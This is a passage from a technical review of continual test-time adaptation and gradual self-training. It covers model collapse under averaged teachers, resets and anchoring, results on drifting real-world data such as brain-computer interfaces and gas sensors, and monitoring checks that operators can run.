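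These comparisons do not isolate the effect of smoothness, because the streams also differ in length. Lim and colleagues follow CCC for about 110,000 batches, while 20 rounds of ImageNet-C take about 23,000 at 5,000 images per corruption. CCC is also gradual only from one batch to the next, whereas the margin argument holds only if the first step is small too and starts from a domain where the model is nearly always right. On CCC the source model is wrong on about five images in six, so the jump from clean photographs to the stream is large, and the smooth transitions connect one hard domain to another. A fair test would start with clean images, raise the severity slowly, and compare the result with a sudden jump to the same severity on a stream of the same length.

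### How an averaged teacher collapses

To find out what the averaged teacher contributes, Sójka and colleagues removed CoTTA's other safeguards, keeping only its loss and its teacher. They compared the averaged teacher with one fixed at the source weights.

| Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

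On the standard benchmark, which goes through the corruptions once, the two teachers look almost equally good. Only the longer streams reveal the difference. Applying the teacher's update rule repeatedly shows why. If $\theta_0$ is the source model and $\theta_i$ is the student after batch $i$, the teacher after $n$ batches is

$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha^{n-i}\theta_i.$$

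After $n$ batches, the source model's direct share of the teacher is $\alpha^n$, which shrinks towards zero. One round of ImageNet-C takes about 1,170 batches, so with $\alpha = 0.999$ this share is 31% after one round, 10% after two and 3% after three. Accuracy began to fall after the second round with CoTTA's loss, and after the third with a different loss. By then the teacher consisted almost entirely of past students, so its labels repeated their mistakes and the next student learned those mistakes again.

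A slower teacher delays the problem. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, the source's share is still 10% after 20 rounds, but less than a thousandth of a percent after 100. CoTTA with this setting did better than the fixed teacher over 20 rounds and much worse over 100. Tuning $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing how long the stream will last.

Sójka and colleagues also ran four complete methods, all using an averaged teacher, on five long streams with batches of 10 and 64 images. In 21 of the 40 cases, the method finished at least one point below the unadapted model. With a fixed teacher, this happened in three cases, all with batches of 10. In most experiments with the averaged teacher, the adapted model misclassified a growing number of images that the source model classified correctly. With the fixed teacher, that number stayed level.

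A fixed teacher prevents most collapses, but the accuracy it preserves is often modest. With batches of 64, three of the four methods with a fixed teacher averaged between 44.5% and 46.1% across the five streams, slightly below the 46.4% from recomputing the batch statistics without any learning. The fourth method, AdaContrast, reached 50.4%, and RDumb reached 53.3%. With batches of 10, where the statistics are less reliable, two of the four methods with a fixed teacher clearly beat recomputed statistics.

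### A test that found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent for 256 batches without a reset and saw no sign of collapse. They cycled through six corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with 200 images per batch. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that corruption returned after 160 batches of others. But in tests by Sójka and colleagues on the same dataset, with batches of 64, Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy, against 56.5% for the source model.

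The two studies used test streams of very different lengths. Sójka and colleagues used three million images, or about 47,000 updates, while Guha Majumdar and Saha used 51,200 images and 256 updates. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 51,200 in 28 minutes. Apart from length, the data differ only in the number of corruption types, six in one study and fifteen in the other. Neither severity nor the source model explains the disagreement, because both teams used the highest severity and the same type of network, whose accuracy without adaptation was 56.5% in each study.

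Length is therefore the most likely explanation. Smaller batches may also have contributed, because they make each update noisier and neither team varied length and batch size separately for Tent. Guha Majumdar and Saha claim stability only for the length they tested.

The difficulty of the data also affects whether a model collapses. Lim and colleagues tested ETA, which minimizes entropy on a selected part of each batch, at three difficulty levels of CCC. ETA scored 43.2% at the easy level, compared with 33.9% for the source model. It scored 19.0% against 16.9% at the medium level, and 0.3% against 1.3% at the hard level. A short test on mild data is therefore poor evidence that a method will stay stable in use.

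### Resetting the model

The simplest protection against accumulating errors is to reset the model at regular intervals. RDumb, from the same 2023 work as CCC, adapts by entropy minimization and restores every weight to its source value after a fixed number of batches, such as 1,000. Errors can then accumulate for at most that many batches, however long the stream. But each reset also erases everything useful the model has learned from the stream, and Lim and colleagues observed a sharp drop in accuracy after each one.

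This loss matters most when conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated four hard ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times and compared accuracy on the first and last rounds:

| Method | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID with periodic full resets | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| ROID with adaptive partial resets | 35.7 | 43.0 |

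The full resets kept ROID stable but prevented it from improving. PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for long-term adaptation, also stayed stable, but at a much lower accuracy. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PeTTA paper includes a proof of collapse on a mixture of Gaussian classes. Errors disappeared in the 2020 analysis of Gaussian classes, but that analysis assumed unlimited data and an exact refit at every step.

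PeTTA monitors how far the model has moved from its source weights, and adjusts both the strength of the pull back towards them and how fast the teacher updates. The evidence on whether this prevents collapse is mixed. On CCC, Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% accuracy for PeTTA against 16.8% for the source model, which counts as collapse. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% against 16.9% at the medium level. The two teams used different code, and it is unclear from their results which difference in set-up was responsible.

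The adaptive resets in the last row are the method of Lim and colleagues. They use the fact that a collapsing model predicts fewer and fewer classes. For each batch, the method averages the network's raw scores over the images, turns the average into probabilities $p_c$, and calculates the concentration

$$C = \sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

With 1,000 classes, $C$ is −6.9 if the probabilities are spread evenly and 0 if they are all on one class. The method resets part of the network whenever $C$ rises above its running average. The further $C$ is above that average, the more layers the method resets, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. An extra penalty pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their past values.

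On the hard level of CCC, these changes raised ROID's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic full resets. Both the timing and the partial scope of the resets helped. In an ablation on one version of the stream, the complete method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets came at a fixed interval and 16.0% when each reset covered the whole network. How well a fixed interval works also depends on the benchmark's schedule. When Lim and colleagues made each corruption last for a random number of batches, full resets lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level from 16.5% to 16.0%.

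Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a run of similar inputs, such as an hour of cars. Comparing $C$ with a running average helps if the imbalance lasts, because the average adjusts to it. A sudden run can still trigger an unnecessary reset, but accuracy improved in one experiment when Lim and colleagues allowed more unnecessary resets. They chose the method's settings on a small part of the hard CCC data, which is also where its advantage is largest, although the model still misclassifies nearly four in five images there.

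### How quickly a model can recover

Zhou and colleagues replace the question of how much error accumulates with the question of how long a model takes to recover after a shift. The recovery complexity $\tau(\epsilon, \delta)$ is the number of batches after which, at every later batch, the probability that the excess error is above $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$. The excess is measured against the model that an operator would get by minimizing the unsupervised loss perfectly on the current distribution, within a limited distance of the source weights. For a method that takes one gradient step per batch, the recovery time is at most of the order of

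$$\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta_W + \epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\Delta_W$ is the size of the shift in $W_1$, and $\alpha$ measures how well the gradient of the unsupervised loss agrees with the gradient that true labels would give. This $\alpha$ is different from the teacher's averaging rate. Halving $\alpha$ makes recovery take four times as long. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches needed to recover but leaves the number of images the same. The size of the shift has little effect on recovery time because it appears only inside a logarithm.

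The factor $C_\phi$ is the price of correlated inputs. If the dependence between examples fades by a factor $\varrho$ with each step along the stream, then

$$C_\phi = 1 + \frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}.$$

With $\varrho = 0.25$, $C_\phi$ is 5, so a batch of 64 images is equivalent to about 13 independent ones. With $\varrho = 0.81$, it is equivalent to fewer than two. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no method relying only on such gradients can recover much faster than the formula allows, so a much faster method would need other information, such as labels.

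To cover gradual and abrupt change together, they approximate the stream by a series of constant stretches. Starting from the first distribution, they declare a new stretch whenever the data have moved more than $\Delta_W/2$ from the start of the current one. If the total path length is $V$, there are at most about $2V/\Delta_W$ such shifts. If there are $K$ shifts in $T$ batches, the share of batches on which the excess error is above $\epsilon$ is at most

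$$\delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

For example, suppose a stream of 100,000 batches has a path length of 10, $\Delta_W$ is 0.1 and each recovery takes 100 batches. Then there are at most 200 shifts, and recovery takes at most 20% of the stream. With $\delta = 5\%$, the model meets its error target on about three quarters of the batches. If the stream continues at the same pace, $K$ and $T$ grow together and this share stays the same, so the bound is still informative after a million batches, unlike the earlier ones.

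The theory gives gradual change one advantage, which is that it allows a smaller error target. The resolution $\Delta_W$ must be at least twice the largest single step, and the error target must be larger than a constant times $\Delta_W$. If the same path length of 10 came as ten jumps of 1, $\Delta_W$ would have to be at least 2 instead of 0.1. The model would have fewer shifts to recover from, but the smallest error target the theorem covers would be 20 times as high.

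The guarantee does not grow, because it rests on strong assumptions that exclude collapse. Zhou and colleagues assume that the weights stay within a neighbourhood of the source model, where the unsupervised loss has a single minimum that every update moves towards. They also assume that the gradients of the unsupervised and true losses broadly agree. In the two-point example, direct self-training violates this last assumption, because the classifier with zero loss on the pseudo-labels is wrong about every example. The margin argument therefore has to prove this agreement, whereas the recovery theory assumes it.

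Their experiments suggest that the assumption is reasonable on three corruption benchmarks, where the measured agreement was positive and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each. But when the classes arrived in strongly correlated order, the agreement became negative and Tent collapsed.

### The cost of an anchor

A fixed teacher, a reset and a pull towards the source weights all limit errors by limiting how far the model can move. That limit becomes a problem when the stream drifts permanently away from the source. In the two-point example, the source classifier labels the intermediate domain correctly and the whole target incorrectly. A fixed teacher would give the student those wrong labels, and a reset just before the target would restore the classifier that produces them. Gradual self-training succeeds there only because each model takes its labels from the previous one,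 which is the feedback that these methods are meant to break.

CoTTA's random restoration has a similar effect. Suppose adaptation moves a weight by the same amount $d$ with every batch, and the method restores each weight with a probability of 1% per batch. The weight's average displacement then levels off at $99d$, about a tenth of the $1{,}000d$ it would reach after 1,000 batches without restoration.

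Corruption benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this drawback of anchoring. Their images are all altered versions of ordinary photographs, the sequences often repeat, and the labels never change, so a model that stays close to the source is never far from a good solution. These benchmarks therefore favour anchoring more than data from a camera with a slowly ageing sensor would. The drawback still appeared when Sójka and colleagues fixed CoTTA's teacher, which lowered CoTTA's accuracy on 20 rounds of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. They point out that a fixed teacher keeps the student from exploring weights far from the source, and they tried letting the teacher adapt for a limited time before fixing it.

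A method can adapt to the stream without changing the network's weights. The one in *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps running statistics of what each class looks like in recent data. For each image, it estimates whether a correction based on these statistics would improve on the source model's prediction, and applies the correction fully, partly or not at all. On one abrupt round of ImageNet-C with a transformer network, it scored 61.9%, compared with 44.2% for the source model, 45.2% for CoTTA and 49.0% for Tent. Always applying the full correction gave 58.6%. Over ten rounds, the selective method's accuracy stayed between 61.9% and 62.6%, while one of the rival methods collapsed. The selective method still depends on the source model, because it updates the statistics using its own predictions, which start from the source model's. If the source model is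 confidently wrong about a whole class, the statistics will be wrong too.

*CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach for text classifiers, updating the teacher faster after a larger shift. This helps a model that has fallen behind, but a large shift is also when the student's labels are least reliable. The margin argument suggests instead that the teacher should move freely while the steps are small and be held back after a jump.

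When a model has moved a long way, neither rule can use unlabelled data to determine whether it has followed the drift or adapted wrongly. An operator can check by labelling a few dozen current examples from time to time and comparing the adapted model with the source model on them. If the adapted model does better, the operator can make it the new anchor. Resets would then return the model to a recent, checked state instead of the state it was deployed in.

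## Evidence from data that drifted in use

In the corruption streams of the previous section, researchers chose how fast the images changed and kept the classes fixed. Data collected over months or years are a harder test of gradual self-training, because nobody controlled the speed of change or the classes. Few researchers have run self-training on such data and compared it with both a frozen model and adaptation in a single step. The clearest successes come from brain implants, where the pseudo-labels were better than the model's own predictions.

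### Drift that is gradual on average

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time* from five timestamped datasets covering six tasks. For each task, they trained a model on earlier years and compared its performance on held-out data from those years with its performance on later data.

| Task | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of the student in a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
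| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The figures are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the average drop in these figures is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score.

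Yao and colleagues looked for datasets on which performance falls gradually from one period to the next, and left out sudden shifts. This rule limits how fast a model's error changes but not how far any example moves. The mixed digit domains of 2020 would satisfy such a rule, yet gradual self-training failed on them. The drift is also less steady than the rule suggests. On the portraits, models trained on photographs from before 1970 did better on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986. The hospital records give dates only to within three years, to protect patients' privacy, so researchers cannot divide them into shorter steps. For the news headlines, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that occur in every year, which excludes classes that appear or vanish.

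*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes the drift in the portraits as smooth and the drift in the satellite images as a mixture of changes over time and between places. Two satellite images taken a month apart can differ greatly if they show different places, so sorting the images by date does not guarantee small steps.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. They did not include pseudo-labelling, so the benchmark measures how much drift reduces performance but does not test whether self-training can recover the loss. Of the benchmark's five datasets, Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training only on the portraits, where it gave a modest gain.

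### Labels corrected by a language model

Some people with paralysis have electrodes in the brain that record activity while they attempt to write or speak, and a decoder turns the activity into text. The electrodes shift and the neurons change, so the decoder becomes less accurate over time. Collecting true labels requires the user to stop and copy prescribed sentences.

Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, updated a handwriting decoder without such interruptions. After each sentence, their method works as follows:

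1. The decoder turns the neural activity into probabilities for each letter.
2. A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is in English, combines these probabilities into the most plausible sentence.
3. The procedure retrains the decoder to produce that sentence, using a mixture of new recordings and stored ones from earlier days.

One man used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. In each session, he wrote some sentences with a frozen decoder and others with the updated one. The frozen decoder got 26.5% of words wrong and the updated one 6.2%. Fan and colleagues then reran the recordings from days 28 to 228 to compare several methods on the same sentences:

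| Method | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| No update | 23.2% |
| Aligning the new signals with those of the first day | 23.0% |
| Retraining on the language model's sentences | 3.7% |
| Retraining on the true sentences | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the language model. When Fan and colleagues retrained the decoder on its own uncorrected output, which is close to plain self-training, it got 19.2% of letters wrong, compared with 4.8% for the full method. These are letter errors before any correction, so they aren't comparable with the word errors above.

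The sessions were about a month apart on average, which was probably too long for plain self-training. In earlier work, a similar decoder got 1.5% of letters wrong on a new day less than a week away, but its accuracy dropped significantly after more than two weeks. A language model can help over longer gaps because its knowledge of English doesn't change as the neural signals drift. If the activity for "h" has drifted so far that the decoder reads "the" as "tbe", plain self-training would teach the decoder that this activity means "b". The language model changes the word back to "the", which gives the decoder the correct label, "h".

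The participant copied sentences from a standard collection of English prose, but this correction works less well when the intended text is unusual. A language model might turn an uncommon surname into a common word, and retraining would then teach the decoder the mistake. Fan and colleagues tested wrong labels by randomly altering letters in the true sentences, and the updated decoder's error rose almost in line with the share of altered letters. But random mistakes are easier to average out than one that recurs every time the same name appears.

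The approach also worked for attempted speech in a second participant, over a shorter period. In *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025) take one gradient step per sentence, change only the decoder's input layer and store no earlier data. They trained on 12 days of recordings and tested on the next eight days for which the benchmark has test data. The share of wrong words ranged from 30.8% to 64.9% without updates and from 27.0% to 30.5% with them. More than a quarter of the words in the pseudo-labels were therefore wrong, yet the errors did not build up over the eight days. When trained on 15 days of recordings, the decoder got worse by less without updates. Its error rose from 23.9% to 32.3% over the next five test days, while the updated decoder's stayed at 23% to 24%.

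The longest record comes from a third participant, who used a speech decoder at home for 19 months. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he communicated 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% himself, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. His ratings and corrections show which decoded sentences were right, information that self-training lacks. When Card and colleagues retrained the decoder from scratch, they used only sentences he had copied from a screen or confirmed as correct.

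These figures are for the updated system and do not measure how a frozen decoder would have performed. The signals also drifted less than in the first participant. On three of the four electrode arrays, the pattern of speech-related activity stayed similar (cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical) even between days 18 months apart.

### One jump against daily steps

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, directly compared small steps with a single jump. They studied the same man as Fan and colleagues, but decoded his attempts to move a cursor on a screen. A cursor decoder outputs a velocity, so there are no classes to keep apart, but the neural activity for different directions of movement must stay distinct.

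Drift was measured as the angle between the weights of decoders fitted to different recordings, where 90° means the decoders have nothing in common. The median angle was 41° within a single session and 71° between sessions one to two weeks apart. Across pairs of sessions from five years of recordings, every unsupervised method tested worked when the drift was small and failed once the angle passed roughly 90°.

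One method, PRI-T, retrains the decoder on pseudo-labels that come from the structure of the task. For example, if the cursor moves steadily towards one corner, the user is probably aiming at something there. A probabilistic model finds the most likely sequence of targets behind a noisy cursor path and gives more weight to targets inferred with higher confidence. A simpler method, RTI, assumes that before each selection the user was heading for the selected point. A third method ignores targets and aligns the distribution of the new signals with that of the old ones.

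Wilson and colleagues compared many strategies by simulating a user over 60 days, with noise and average drift matched to the real recordings. The table gives the average time to reach a target at the end of the simulation.

| Method | One jump from day 0 to day 60 | A step every day |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoder, speed adjusted daily | 9.6 s | – |
| Aligning the signals | 8.6 s | about 3 s |
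| Targets inferred from selections (RTI) | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Targets inferred from cursor paths (PRI-T) | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Retraining on the true targets | 1.5 s | – |

The daily steps recovered nearly everything that the single jump could not, as the margin argument predicts. But the comparison favours small steps in two ways. The daily methods used 60 days of data, while the single jump used one. Wilson and colleagues also made the simulated drift steadier from day to day than it is in current implants, to represent future devices with more electrodes.

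The alignment method fell behind even with daily steps. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is because a user moves in all directions about equally often, which makes the signals nearly symmetrical. A rotated version of the signals then looks much like the original, so unlabelled data isn't enough to determine the angle. Each daily alignment adds a small error that later alignments don't remove. Retraining on inferred targets removed such errors. When Wilson and colleagues let the decoder drift to at least 70° from the correct direction and then switched to inferred targets, the error fell far below its starting level.

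This recovery depends on the algorithm and also on the user, who sees the cursor going wrong and steers it back, so the target can still be inferred from its path. In the old recordings, the user was reacting to a different decoder and could not correct the stale one's errors, which may explain why the same method failed on distant pairs of sessions.

In a real test over 28 days, PRI-T beat both a frozen decoder and the alignment method, and its advantage was largest when the signals differed most from those on the first day. The drift was uneven, and a frozen model can become useful again after it has failed. The frozen decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28, probably because the activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

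### Sensors whose classes come and go

Gas sensor data are an example of drift in which classes drop out of the data over time. In 2012, Vergara and colleagues released 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases over 36 months. The sensors aged during that time, and the measurements are divided into ten batches in date order. Labels are usually available only at the start, according to *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024), so gradual self-training should suit this problem.

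Some batches are far apart in time, and class proportions change between them. According to *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026), the ninth batch combines months 24 and 30, and the last contains only month 36, which leaves two gaps of six months. *TDACNN* (2021) lists no toluene in batches three to five. Monthly counts in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) show that one gas made up 525 of the 731 measurements in month 10 and was absent in months 11 and 12. A model refitted on batches three to five cannot follow the drift in toluene readings, and the sensors have aged further by the time the gas returns.

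*Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) reports a test close to plain self-training on these data. The experimenters trained neural networks on two batches, then continued training them on later batches, using the networks' own predictions as labels. This gave no significant improvement. The result is consistent with the data violating the assumptions behind gradual self-training, but it does not show which violation was responsible, or whether refitting with stronger regularization would have worked.

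More recent results on this dataset can hide failures on individual gases. The 2026 paper follows the original evaluation protocol and reports only each method's score on its best-performing gas. The last batch has 600 measurements of each gas, so a classifier that labels everything as ethanol would score 100% on its best gas and 17% overall.

*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that, in another gas dataset from Vergara's group, the sensors' resting values jumped between recording sessions. Because the experimenters recorded the gases in blocks, the resting value often indicated which gas came next. A classifier could score well by recognizing the session, and self-training that follows clusters might follow sessions instead of gases.

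### Newer text and new malware

In text, the drift is milder and the gain from self-training is smaller. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) trained a model on old labelled text, used it to label newer text, and trained a second model on both. The second model consistently did better than the first. At finding the names of people, places and organizations, it even beat a model trained on only the newer text with true labels, though training on true labels for both periods was better still. The second model had more text to learn from than the models it beat, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of self-labelling from any benefit of extra data.

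They also labelled all the text from the years in between and added it to the training set, which neither helped nor hurt. This is closer to pooled self-training than to gradual self-training, because the new text was added to one large training set. If the drift is mild enough that the original model still labels recent text well, shorter steps would add little.

Other studies have found less benefit. *Keeping in Time* (2023) cites later work by Ushio and colleagues in which self-labelling was less effective for finding names than models trained for specific periods. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found that language models lost accuracy on newer social-media posts even when their unlabelled general training text covered the same period. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) reports that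 the entropy-based method EATA lowered performance on clinical notes. The paper proposes training instead on old human-labelled examples that resemble the shifted ones.

*ADAPT* (2025) notes that in malware detection, drift affects malicious programs more often than harmless ones, so it sets separate rules for accepting pseudo-labels in each class. Kumar and colleagues' example of exponential error growth is similar in that only the positive class moves. A single confidence cut-off for both classes would tend to discard new malware and keep harmless programs, which hides the drift. A new malware family may also have no predecessor, in which case no sequence of small steps leads to it.

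*MORPH* (Alam et al., 2024) cites gradual domain adaptation as a reason to expect self-training to work on malware, but it combines self-training with active learning, in which an expert labels a few examples that the system selects. Those labels can cover cases where the argument from gradual shift does not hold.

### Checks an operator can run

Several checks on unlabelled data can show that the conditions for gradual self-training don't hold, but none can prove that they do. The first compares consecutive time windows. The operator groups the inputs by predicted class and measures the distance, preferably in the network's internal representation, from each new example to its nearest neighbour of the same class in the previous window. In many dimensions, examples from the same distribution can be far apart, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the distances between two random halves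 of the previous window. The largest few percent of the distances matter more than the average, which barely changes when a hospital replaces one scanner in twenty.

This comparison can reveal long steps and new clusters. A related measure, the share of inputs with scores close to zero, rises when data fill the gap around the boundary. Neither can detect whether two classes swapped places between windows or whether the labelling rule changed.

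Predicted class proportions are easier to monitor. If a class disappears from the predictions or absorbs nearly all of them, the model may have collapsed. The data may also have changed, as when one gas went from 72% of the measurements to none within a month. If the model swaps two classes, the proportions can stay the same, as they do under direct self-training in the two-point example.

A frozen copy of the original model helps to interpret such changes. If the same swing in proportions appears in both models' outputs, the inputs have probably changed. If it appears only in the adapted model's outputs, the adaptation is the likelier cause. The frozen copy also shows whether adaptation still helps, as it did on day 28 of the cursor test. But comparing the models doesn't show which one is right when they disagree, or rule out that both are wrong when they agree.

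Settling that requires fresh labels. A random sample of 50 examples measures an accuracy of 80% to within about 11 points either way, and 200 examples narrow this to between 5 and 6. Samples this small can detect a collapse in accuracy or a large change in the labelling rule, but not a slow decline of a point a month. They also contain few examples of rare classes. If 5% of inputs are malware, a sample of 50 contains two or three malicious programs on average, so the operator should sample extra examples from each predicted class and reweight the results.

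Finding out which of two models is better takes fewer labels if the operator labels only the examples on which they disagree, because the other examples don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that a two-class adapted model and its frozen copy disagree on 10% of inputs. A random sample of 50 would include about five disagreements. If the operator instead labels 50 disagreements and the adapted model is right on 35 of them, its overall accuracy is about 4 points higher, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This sample leaves out the mistakes that both models make, so the operator still needs the random sample.

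Before the system goes live, the operator needs to write a rule for when to stop adapting. Fan and colleagues stopped each update when the training loss fell below a set threshold, because lowering it further made the decoder learn the mistakes in its pseudo-labels. In the home speech system of Card and colleagues, the software held back about a third of new sentences from training and kept an update only if accuracy on those sentences improved. If the labels for the held-back sentences come from the same model, an update that repeats the model's mistakes can pass this test.

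A rule for a deployed classifier could pause updates and call for new labels in any of these cases:

- The largest movements between windows exceed anything the model has previously followed with labelled confirmation.
- A class vanishes from the adapted model's predictions but not from the frozen model's.
- The adapted model loses to the frozen one on labelled disagreements.
- The system has been idle for longer than the interval over which adaptation is known to work. For the cursor decoder, a week or two was enough for the median angle to reach 71°.

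While updates are paused, the operator can return to the last version that passed a labelled check. If the labels change but the inputs don't, only the labelled comparison can trigger the rule, and both models may be wrong in the same way. The operator therefore also needs to label a random sample at fixed dates, even when no alarm has gone off.
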